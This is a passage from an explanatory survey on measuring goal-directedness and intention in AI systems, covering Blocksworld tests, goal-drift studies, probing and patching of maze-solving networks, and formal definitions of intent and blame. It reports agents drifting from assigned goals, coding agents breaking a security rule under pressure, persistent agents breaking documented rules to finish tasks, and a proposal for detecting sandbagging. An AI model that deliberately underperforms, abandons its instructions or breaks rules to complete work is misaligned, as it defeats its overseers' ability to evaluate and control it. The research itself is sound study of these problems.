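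The shortfall was clearest in how the models measured blocks. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Most models then failed to arrange the blocks optimally, although taking fewer readings could be sensible, because finding the tallest blocks doesn't require knowing the exact height of a short one. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Two readings differed by only 0.12 cm, and a third was 11.32 cm, more than any block's possible height. The model wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but it took no more and built a suboptimal tower.

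A model can get a good result without measuring carefully. In an Information Gathering run, the same model took four readings of each of the two blocks that looked tallest and one reading of each of the others. It built the tallest possible tower, but one reading of a block it chose was lower than the single reading of each block it rejected. More readings of the rejected blocks would have made the choice safer.

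No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness because they built towers about as well during the full task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect in the separate test but no better than the other models on the full task.

The models' ranking was roughly the same on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. The ranking also broadly matched how many readings each model took in the height test and how persistently it rebuilt a 15-block tower that kept falling down. However, the Gemini models, three of the eight, were exceptions in the falling-tower test, so that test adds only weak support.

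### Whether encouragement helps

Encouragement might help if a model is holding back, so Everitt and colleagues tried it with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below the level predicted from its measuring ability.

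*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar imbalance in five models on a much wider range of tasks. Telling a model that its effort would make no real difference reliably reduced the quality of its work and the effort it appeared to make. Promises of money, appeals to purpose and threats had mixed effects. The paper suggests that some apparent limits on what models can do may be limits on effort. But it measured effort partly by the length of replies and partly by another language model's ratings, and a model told "there is no point in trying hard" may just be taking that as an instruction to keep its answer short.

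### Other explanations for the shortfall

Language models often do worse as their input gets longer, which could make a composite task harder than its parts. Everitt and colleagues tested this by giving the Gemini models the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the composite task, so length did not fully explain their worse performance on it. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

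Failure to combine skills is harder to rule out. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in language model agents, reports that agents frequently fail a whole task even when they carry out most of its steps correctly. Some of these failures are accumulated errors. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed only about 60% of the time. The Blocksworld simulation allows for this by including errors from every subtask. But the review also reports that long runs fail more often than a constant error rate would predict, perhaps because agents rarely notice and undo early mistakes. Under the formula, this extra failure would count as a lack of goal-directedness. In the logs, the models nearly always had the right plan, so gross misunderstanding is unlikely, but they may still have been weak at carrying the plan out.

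Overconfidence might also explain why a model takes too few measurements. *ACCORD* (2026) describes agents that find a file they need, don't read it, and write code for the format they expect it to have. It attributes this to agents treating information as optional when they are already confident, even if their confidence is misplaced. Such an agent may be pursuing its goal as hard as it can, but with a mistaken view of what the goal requires. The height test is some evidence against this explanation in Blocksworld, since the same models took more readings when measuring was their only task.

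These problems make scores too low, but low effort on the subtasks can make them too high. Suppose the mouse could have identified the right side 98% of the time in the smell test if it had tried harder. Its true E* would be 0.86, not 0.72, and its score would fall from 0.83 to 0.69. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks demand less goal-directedness than large ones. Their results support this, because the models did better on the subtasks than on the full task. But the models may still have held back on the subtasks, and a system that held back equally on the subtasks and the full task would score 1.

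This also limits *GDM paper*'s proposal to treat an unexpectedly low score as a warning of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance in a test. The measure would detect a model that held back only on the composite task, but not one that also held back on the subtasks.

Instructions also affect how fully models use their abilities. In Cognitive Effort, models tended to stop at their first answer, so the researchers told them in the prompt that the problem effectively required checking every possible arrangement. Several models then made full use of their abilities on that task. In Information Gathering, the researchers told models only that they could take several readings, not that they should, so part of the difference between the tasks may come from the wording.

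Finally, the stated goal may not be the model's only one. Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, and may also train them to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block nine times. Everitt and colleagues compare this with an animal that wants food but also saves energy. The low score would then correctly measure how far the model pursues the stated goal, but it would be wrong to call the model unmotivated.

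### Tests of distraction and goal drift

Developers have since replaced all eight models, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on models from 2026. Newer studies mostly compare the same model with and without something that pulls it away from its goal, so they don't need to estimate its ability from subtasks.

Arghal and colleagues used a key to distract a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a maze. The model reliably fetched the key when it needed one to open a door. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In mazes with two equally good routes, putting a useless key on one of them lowered the success rate from 75.5% to 71.4%, a difference that could be chance. The model could clearly go straight to the exit, so the detours in the first experiment are better evidence that it pursued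 its goal imperfectly than a low success rate would be.

*Goal drift* is a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by putting language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. News stories and emails then argued for a competing goal, such as profit, without ever ordering the agent to change. The main score is

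drift = share invested in line with the goal in an undisturbed run − the same share under pressure,

or zero if the result is negative. An agent that invests 80% of its budget in the right stocks when undisturbed and 60% under pressure has a drift of 0.2.

The four models' drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 with a plain instruction to maximise profits, and from 0.25 to 0.37 with a plain instruction to minimise emissions. Telling the models to ignore everything except the assigned goal reduced drift significantly. In a harder version, the agent had to pursue the competing goal temporarily, then return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing the competing goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in 240 runs. Models were worse at selling stocks that no longer fit their goal than at buying ones that did.

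Arike and colleagues also investigated what causes the drift. When they replaced the temporary phase with filler text of the same length, most models drifted much less, so length alone did not explain the drift. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with repeated nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, an agent can drift because it copies its past behaviour, without having come to prefer another goal.

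*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models showed almost no drift under pressure over 30 steps. But when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the trading tests. GPT-5 mini's drift after a takeover largely disappeared when the instructions stated that the budget included stocks the fund already held, so its apparently weak pursuit of the goal was partly due to misunderstanding the budget. In a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to sort a queue of patients, most models recovered fully from the bad start.

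*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence that trained-in aims compete with instructions. Coding agents were given a rule that favoured one value over another, then shown code comments arguing against it. When the rule favoured speed over security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking it to breaking it every time by the ninth of twelve requests, but it rarely broke the reverse rule. The two versions involved the same code and similar skills, so a lack of ability can't easily explain the difference. However, some of the comments cited the authority of auditors or lawyers, and a human programmer might reasonably have obeyed those.

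*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard criterion for goal drift. An agent that changes its priorities after receiving new intelligence may be adapting as it should, but the same change without a good reason would be drift. Arike and colleagues' formula distinguishes the two cases only if the experimenter has already decided which stocks are right.

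### Tests of persistence

A test can also separate pursuit of a goal from ability by making each piece of work easy and asking for a lot of it. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to collect a set number of items from software repositories, and a program checked that each item was valid and new. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 completed many of the tasks that required 50 items, but only three of the nine that required 100 in each condition.

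The agents seem to have failed more from losing track of their work than from giving up. In a related set of small data-processing jobs, agents still completed none of the tasks when they were prevented from stopping early. When software kept a list of finished and unfinished jobs for them, they completed 25% to 50%. A test of persistence can therefore also measure how well agents keep track of their work.

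Agents can also stay on task for a long time and still do mediocre work. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had four systems, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, build browser games from scratch. Runs averaged about 1,000 calls to the model, and the longest took 14,407. In the logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal, yet the best system scored only 64.7 out of 100 for meeting the specification. The systems whose games people preferred tested the running game as well as its code, so gathering information may still be a weak point, as it was in Blocksworld.

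### Comparison with reward maximisation

A system with a GD of 1 earns as much reward as any policy within its abilities could, whereas a reward maximiser earns as much as any possible policy could. The GD definition suits real systems better, because a weak chess player can score 1 without playing like a grandmaster. Unlike inverse reinforcement learning, it takes the task's reward as given and measures how much of the available effort goes into earning it.

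The method also needs a task that divides into parts, with a known way to predict performance on the whole task from performance on the parts. Stacking blocks qualifies, but running a company or writing a good novel doesn't. Everitt and colleagues hope that scores on divisible tasks indicate how a model will behave on others. The similar rankings partly support this, but all four tasks involve the same blocks. The researchers say that properly establishing the measure would take hundreds of tasks in many fields.

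A high GD score is only as desirable as the reward, which someone else supplies. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave agents tasks that they could not complete without breaking a documented rule. Making the agents more persistent raised the rate of violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with everything or expressed trust. It returned to roughly its original level only when the user asked the agent to justify each action before allowing the next. If the reward counted only finished tasks, the agents that broke the rules would get the higher GD. An evaluator would have to include the rules in the reward to prevent this.

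## Evidence of goals inside a model

Two systems can behave identically on every test anyone has run and still differ inside. Suppose an experimenter trains two mice in mazes where the cheese is always in the top right corner. One learns to look for cheese, while the other learns to run to the corner. No test in those mazes can distinguish them, but they will go different ways if the cheese is moved. An experimenter who could read the mice's goals from their brains could predict this.

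Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that inferring agency from behaviour alone confuses the behaviour with agency. They point out that agents built to try as wide a range of actions as possible can perform as well as agents built to maximise reward. They also propose an internal condition for agency, which is that a system's own past activity must change the rules by which it transforms information. A thermostat fails this condition however well it controls the temperature. Kagan and colleagues don't claim that meeting the condition is enough to make a system an agent.

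Someone who agrees with Dennett that goals are patterns in behaviour can still look inside a system to predict what it will do in new situations. Supporters and critics of this view therefore both need to know whether anyone can identify a goal from a network's internals, and whether that goal predicts the network's behaviour.

The usual tool is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read some quantity from a network's internal activity. As a neural network processes an input, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A researcher records these for many inputs, labels each input with the quantity of interest, such as which side the cheese is on, and trains the probe to predict the label. A *linear* probe gives each label k the score

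wₖ · g,

where g is the list of activations and wₖ is a list of weights that training adjusts. It then picks the label with the highest score. If it does well on new inputs, the activations contain information about where the cheese is.

### Policies that suit many rewards

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, tried to train a classifier to detect goal-directedness itself. They call a policy goal-directed if it is near-optimal for many reward functions, especially *sparse* ones, which reward only a few states or moves. Most moves earn nothing under a sparse reward, so a system has to look ahead to do well. Their definition compares three ways of generating a policy:

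- Uniform policy sampling (UPS): pick a random action for each state.
- Uniform reward sampling (URS): give every state or move a random reward, then find a near-optimal policy.
- Uniform sparsity sampling (USS): do the same, but reward only a random selection of states or moves.

The goal-directedness of a policy π is then a ratio such as

G(π) = P(π | URS) / P(π | UPS).

A mouse that can see the cheese has four deterministic policies: seek it, avoid it, always go left and always go right. UPS produces each a quarter of the time. If the reward depends only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, half the random rewards favour getting it and half favour missing it. G is then 0.5/0.25 = 2 for seeking and for avoiding, and 0 for always going left or right. If the reward may also depend on direction, all four policies are equally likely under both methods, so each has a G of 1. Our 80% mouse needs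 an extended version of the definition that allows for random errors.

In larger environments, going through every reward function is impractical, so Xu and Rivera estimate G. They generate equal numbers of policies by two methods and train a classifier to tell which method produced each one. If the classifier assigns probability p to a policy having come from the more goal-directed method, then G = p/(1 − p). For the cheese-seeker, p is 2/3, so G is 2.

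The experiment used 10,000 small environments with 10 states and 4 actions, where the system could always stay put. Simple classifiers could tell optimal policies from random ones. The best clue was that optimal policies got stuck in a single state less often, and the next best was that they passed through states with more exits. But the classifiers could not reliably separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards in general. In environments with a random structure, the optimal policies were spread almost evenly over all possible policies, so there was little for a classifier to detect.

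The results in a simulated taxi game were also mixed. The classifiers learned their training task, but their rating of a policy stayed about the same when Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 of its 500 choices so that the taxi got stuck in loops.

All of these tests used policies rather than the internal activity of a network. To test internal activity, Xu and Rivera trained versions of Meta's language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. One version received feedback on every token of a text, which they treated as a dense reward, and another on a single random token, which they treated as a sparse reward. A classifier trained on the two models' activations then correctly ranked models trained on different problems by whether they had received feedback on one token, ten tokens or every token. The amount of feedback evidently affects a model's activations, but this is weak evidence about goals,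 because there is no obvious reason why a model that learns from one token per text should pursue a goal more than a model that learns from every token.

### A language model's map of a maze

Arghal and colleagues looked for more specific information inside a model, namely its estimates of its own position and its goal's position, and the moves it is about to make. They gave GPT-OSS-20B a text picture of a maze, with one token per square and the letter G on the goal, and asked for one move at a time. The mazes were 7, 9, 11, 13 or 15 squares on a side, with six wall densities ranging from an open floor to a maze with no loops. For each of the 30 combinations of size and density, they made 10 mazes and ran the model 10 times in each. They compared every move with the shortest routes found by a standard search algorithm.

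The model made the best move every time on open floors and 66.6% of the time in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just relying on a habit such as heading for one corner.

Arghal and colleagues then recorded activations just before the model began its written reasoning and just after it finished. They trained probes to predict what was in a square from these activations and the square's coordinates. A probe with two layers was right about 70% of the time, while a linear probe reached 39% at most, so the information was present but not in a simple form. The two-layer probe correctly labelled 83% to 99% of goal squares, but it also labelled surrounding squares as goals, and only 7% to 30% of the squares it gave that label were correct. The square it rated most likely to be the goal was less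 than two squares from the real one on average, even in the largest mazes.

Reasoning made this map less readable. The probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and the share of goal squares it identified fell from 83% to 56%. But information about the next move became clearer. Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once, so it could not base later predictions on earlier ones. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of five or more moves, the probe did better with activations from before reasoning, but even then it got all of the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but routes often continue in the same direction, so a probe that could read only the first move could also beat guessing.

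### Mistakes that fit a mistaken map

The behavioural tests establish how well the model reaches its goal, and the probes offer an explanation for some of its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues used the probe to reconstruct the maze as the model seemed to represent it, then worked out the best moves on that decoded map. All figures are percentages:

| Side of maze | Moves that were optimal | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were optimal on the decoded map | Goal decoded on the exact square |
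|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 | 80 |
| 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 | 52 |
| 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 | 37 |
| 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 | 40 |
| 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 | 20 |

On average, 57.9% of the wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an imprecise representation of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. Judging moves against the decoded map could fix a weakness of maximum entropy goal-directedness, which gives a mouse no credit for searching sensibly based on a false belief.

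But a wrong map will justify some wrong moves by chance. On an open floor with the goal in a random place, a given move leads towards it nearly half the time. The figures for fairly open mazes, 82% and 88%, are well above that, but the 37% for the densest mazes may not be better than chance. At every size, the real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the decoded map did, so the decoded map can't be an exact record of what the model believed. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by considering up to ten possible positions for the model and the goal. But if a move counts as correct whenever it suits any of them, adding positions can only improve the fit.

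### Changing the goal from inside

A stronger test is to change the internal goal and see whether behaviour changes with it. Arghal and colleagues tried this by *patching*, which means copying activations from one run into another. They used pairs of mazes in which the goal or the model was in a different position, so that the best move also differed. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Patching every layer at once always changed it when done at the tokens describing the maze or at the last token before the answer. This is weak evidence about where a goal is stored, because replacing everything the model computed about the maze is much like showing it a different maze.

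Researchers have had more success with smaller networks. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained to find cheese that was always near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three measures of distance were right about which it would do 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese.

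Partway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, each a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven grids with high values where the cheese was. When they replaced these with the same grids from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes. It changed in 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Raising just one of the 32,768 activations often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network probably had other ways of tracking it.

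The edit changed where the network went, but it may not have changed the network's goal. A mouse tricked into believing that the cheese is on the left goes left, but it still wants cheese. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) comes closer to altering the goal. It studied agents that learn to reach any specified goal and that head for states whose internal representation resembles the goal's. When the researchers gave part of the environment the same representation as the goal, the agents often detoured into it, even on runs where they reached the real goal. When the researchers gave one room the opposite representation, the agents went around it. However, these agents are designed with an explicit representation of the goal, so the researchers knew where to find it.

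Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, altered the plans of an agent that played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, linear probes could decode whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the board, which suggests that the agent had worked out the plan, rather than the probes. The decoded plans also improved when the agent had extra time before its first move.

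Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and its weights for the appropriate direction to the activations at the start of the long one. Doing this at the last layer made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of attempts and push a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random weights of similar size worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of attempts, respectively. The agent was clearly using the plans, but its goal was unchanged, since it still put every box on a target.

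### Information a network contains but does not use

Without an intervention like this, a successful probe may be reading information that the network does not use in its decisions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in image models that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the image that contained objects, but patching those parts no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although a probe could read little of the count there. Failing to find a goal with a probe is therefore not good evidence that the model lacks one.

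Researchers can sometimes distinguish information that a model uses from information that only a probe uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided models' activations into smaller features and removed some of them. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output much more often than removing an equal number that only the probe relied on.

A probe also finds only what its designer has labelled. Arghal and colleagues trained theirs to find the square marked G, which the prompt described as the goal. A model told to avoid G would also need to know where G was, so the probe might work equally well on it. Comparing the two models' activations would give better evidence of a goal, because any difference could reflect what the models were trying to do. The probe also could not have revealed an unexpected goal. For example, it had no label for the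 key that distracted the same model in other mazes.

*Activation oracles* are language models trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. They are meant to be more flexible than methods that require an investigator to choose a fixed list of labels. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) warns that an oracle trained on a model with a hidden concept can develop a blind spot for that concept.

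Even a correct label may not identify the exact goal. A probe can distinguish the goal of reaching any cheese from the goal of reaching one particular cheese only if its training data include cases where the two differ. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that networks may implement the same goal in different ways, so a probe that works on one may fail on another. They also cite research on mice whose brains tracked progress through a task, which suggests that an animal can reach a goal without representing it.

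A network's goal can be described in ever finer detail, but this is less of a problem in practice than in theory. Someone deciding whether to use the cheese-finding network needs to know whether it will go to the cheese or the corner, not whether it would go to a different cheese instead.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes how combining goals differs from combining fixed habits. Suppose a rat sometimes has the goal of reaching a big yellow cheese and a small blue one, and at other times a big yellow cheese and a small pink one. If it combines these goals, it can plan a route to all three cheeses. If it combined its two existing routes instead, it would generally behave differently. An investigator might therefore look for internal states that can be combined like goals to produce sensible behaviour.

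### Stored goals and training rewards

*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 proposal, calls for tests that distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that "genuinely store and stabilise goal information". The maze experiments with GPT-OSS-20B could not have met this standard, because the prompt restated the goal before every move and the model didn't have to retain it. Tests of goal drift are more relevant, since an agent has to stick to its instructions through a long series of messages, but the tests with simulated investment funds measured only behaviour. Combining these tests with probes and patching could show whether an agent that drifts has lost its original goal or still represents it but no longer acts on it.

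A stored goal need not resemble a reward function. During training, a program outside the network calculates the reward and uses it to adjust the network's weights, but the network need not store a copy of the reward function. A utility function fitted to behaviour may also have no counterpart inside the system. For example, a mouse with a high MEG for cheese might contain only a rule for following the smell.

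Some AI safety researchers have suggested that advanced systems will contain a "goal slot", a component that specifies an objective for the rest of the system to pursue. Xu and Rivera give reasons to doubt this, including evidence that residual networks, a common design, work like collections of short and fairly independent paths. Such paths seem poorly suited to the long chains of reasoning involved in a search. Bush and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because they found evidence of planning in a residual network as well as in their main agent. When playing Sokoban, the main agent appeared to search forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. But the goal of Sokoban never changes, so the agent's goal could be built into the way it searches, with no separate slot for anyone to read or edit.

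## Intention defined by comparing alternatives, and the legal standards of intent

Even if we know a system's goal, we may not know which effects of its actions it intends. A mouse heading for cheese leaves footprints as a side effect, and an AI agent that edits files, sends messages and spends money has far more side effects than the mouse.

### Plans and commitments

Early AI research approached intention through logic. It drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described intentions as plans that an agent commits to in order to get what it wants, given what it believes. An agent's intentions must be consistent with one another, even if its desires conflict. Someone in London may want to be in both Los Angeles and Shenzhen tomorrow but can't intend to fly to both. In 1990 Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formalized this idea, which they summed up as "choice with commitment", in logic.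 Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it has a plan that it believes will bring the outcome about, with further conditions to exclude goals it reaches by accident. Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, but Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, point out that frameworks of this kind usually take intention itself as a basic term and do not combine easily with statistical learning. These frameworks suit software whose programmers write down its beliefs, desires and intentions. A trained network has no such list, so someone would have to find out what it intends before the logic could be useful.

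### Fixing the outcome in advance

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention in terms of causes, probabilities and utilities. On their account, an agent intends an outcome if the agent would have had no reason to act had the outcome already been settled.

The definition starts from a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for how each depends on its causes. The agent may be unsure of the correct model or the circumstances, so it assigns a probability to each possibility, and it assigns a utility to each complete description of how things turn out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that it maximises expected utility. An agent performs an action intentionally if it had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected utility. On this account, a person having an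 epileptic seizure doesn't intend it, because they could not have done otherwise.

To find out which outcomes the agent intends, we compare its action a with a *reference set* of alternatives. Take a set O of outcome variables, and let EU(a′, O fixed) be the expected utility of an alternative a′ if the variables in O took the values that a would have given them. The agent *intends to affect* the variables in O if

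1. EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O fixed) for at least one a′ in the reference set, and
2. no smaller subset of O meets this condition.

An agent also intends to affect each variable in such a set. The set may need several members because an agent can have more than one sufficient reason to act. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb to kill two people, and each death is worth 50 to him. If one of them were going to die anyway, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so under a test that fixed one death at a time, he would intend neither. If both were going to die anyway, he would have no reason to plant it, so he intends to affect both.

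An agent may intend to affect a variable without intending the value it ends up with, as when a surgeon operates and the patient dies. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an agent *intends to bring about* an outcome if it intends to affect the variable, thinks its action could produce that outcome, and expects no other possible outcome of the variable to be better. This part of the definition can count outcomes as intended even when the agent has no influence over them, a problem Ward and colleagues later fixed.

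### The trolley and the mouse

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. A bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. If each death has a utility of −1, pulling the lever has a utility of −1 and doing nothing has a utility of −5. The table compares pulling the lever with doing nothing when we fix some of the outcomes as if the bystander had pulled it:

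| Fixed in advance | Utility of doing nothing | At least as good as pulling the lever? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −5 | No |
| The five survive | 0 | Yes |
| The one dies | −6 | No |
| The five survive and the one dies | −1 | Yes |

If the five were safe anyway, the bystander would do better to leave the lever alone, so the bystander intends to save them. If the one person were going to die anyway, the bystander would still have to pull the lever to save the five, so the bystander does not intend that death. The last row meets the first condition but not the second, because fixing the survival of the five is enough by itself.

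In a variant called the loop, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the loop. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the bystander intends the collision but not the death. If the model has one variable for both, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate when the bystander can't imagine the trolley hitting someone without killing them. They accept that intention depends on the model, but a defendant could then describe the means so narrowly that the harm becomes a side effect.

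Suppose the cheese is on the left, getting it has utility +1 and missing it −1, and the mouse goes left. If the mouse were going to get the cheese whichever way it went, going right would be just as good. If footprints were going to appear on the left whichever way it went, it would still miss the cheese by going right. The mouse therefore intends to get the cheese and does not intend to leave footprints.

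Our mouse goes the wrong way in one run out of five. In those runs the other direction had a higher expected utility, so the mouse did not act intentionally and intended nothing by its move. The definition classifies each run separately instead of producing a score, and this mouse intends to get the cheese in 80% of runs. Unlike maximum entropy goal-directedness, the definition also allows for false beliefs, because it uses the mouse's own probabilities. A mouse that goes the wrong way because an experimenter has swapped the smells still intends to get the cheese.

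These verdicts assume we know the mouse's utilities. If we supposed it hated cheese, its wrong turns would be intentional and its correct turns would be slips. Armstrong and Mindermann's result means we can't determine from behaviour alone which description is true.

### Choosing the reference set

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give an example in which comparing an action with every alternative gives the wrong verdict about intent. Daniel, a philanthropist, values each school and each clinic he supports at 1, and running any programme costs him 1. Programme 1 supports five schools and four clinics, for a net value of 8. Programme 2 supports two schools and five clinics, for a net value of 6. Daniel chooses programme 1, and we would say that he intends to support both schools and clinics.

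If the reference set includes programme 2, he appears to care only about schools. If the five schools were going to get support anyway, programme 2 would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, which is more than 8. If the four clinics were going to get support anyway, programme 2 would be worth only 2 + 4 − 1 = 5. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intends to support both, because the five schools alone give him 5 and the four clinics alone give him 4, but together they give him 9, which is more than 8.

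Leaving out alternatives can also hide a motive. Someone can save Tom and Jim but ruin a pair of shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. This person values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue subtracts 1, so they save George for a total of 9 instead of saving Tom and Jim for 8.5. They intend only to save George when the alternative is doing nothing, but they also intend to protect the shoes when the alternative is saving Tom and Jim, because that rescue would total 19 if the shoes were safe anyway.

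Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the alternatives include the default action, which is often to do nothing, and the action society regards as moral. This is sensible guidance, but it makes what looks like a factual question about an agent's mind depend partly on a moral judgement. Two investigators who agree on an AI system's beliefs and utilities could reach different conclusions about what it intended because they disagree about what it ought to have done.

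The calculation can also be long, since a model with 20 outcome variables has over a million sets of variables to check. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect few outcomes to matter to an agent in practice. If no set needs more than three variables, there are only 1,350 to check.

### Blame without intention

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness separately. An agent's *degree of blameworthiness* for an outcome depends on how much less likely the outcome would have been under some alternative a′, and on how costly that alternative was:

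(P(outcome | a) − P(outcome | a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′)/N.

Negative differences in probability and negative extra costs count as 0. The degree of blameworthiness is the highest value across all alternatives. N is a number larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. Tom was certain to die, and the sacrifice would have reduced that probability to 0, so the difference in probability is 1. If the sacrifice has a cost of 9 and N is 10, Bob's degree of blameworthiness is 0.1.

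If leaving the lever alone costs no more than pulling it, the bystander's degree of blameworthiness for the death on the side track is 1, the maximum, although the bystander did not intend it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that many people would call this responsibility rather than blame. Conversely, in an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but Black was ready to persuade Jones to shoot Smith if Jones did not poison him. If the probability that Black would have succeeded is 1, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he intended it.

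Intention depends on the probabilities the agent actually assigned to outcomes, whereas blame can depend on the probabilities it should have assigned. A drunk driver may honestly think an accident is unlikely, and a doctor may not know about a dangerous side effect because he did not read the warnings. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge their blameworthiness by the probabilities that a sober driver or a diligent doctor would have used.

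### How people judge intentions

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents an earlier model that uses influence diagrams and a similar test. An agent intends an outcome if removing it from the diagram would change the best policy. The researchers compared the model with the judgements of 100 people recruited online. In each story, a man called Hank diverted a trolley from one track to another. The tracks held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. Participants answered yes-or-no questions about whether Hank's action was permissible, whether he acted in order to kill those on the side track, and whether he acted in order not to kill those on the main track. They also rated on a slider whether Hank thought all lives should count equally or only those of loved ones.

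The model infers Hank's wishes from his action. If Hank diverts the trolley from one stranger to two, he can't be trying to minimise deaths, so the model raises the probability that he wanted to kill. If the person he saves is his brother, he may simply have wanted to save him. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97, or 0.95 with three adjustable parameters instead of five. In every scenario, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill, even though he did both.

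The fit is impressive, but the researchers adjusted the model's parameters to the same answers they were trying to explain. All 11 scenarios also had the same track layout, so whether the model classed the deaths as intended depended mostly on what it inferred about Hank's wishes. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how people infer desires than about how they separate means from side effects. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' evidence for that distinction was an earlier finding that people judge diverting the trolley less permissible in the loop than on an ordinary side track. This fits their model, in which hitting the person is part of the plan only in the loop.

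They also applied the model to a case that requires planning ahead. One person is on the main track, five are on the side track, and a second switch leads from the side track to an empty one. Someone who throws the first switch sends the trolley towards the five. The model classifies this as the first step of a plan to throw both switches and save everyone, which is close to what Bratman meant by an intention.

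### Direct intent, oblique intent and recklessness

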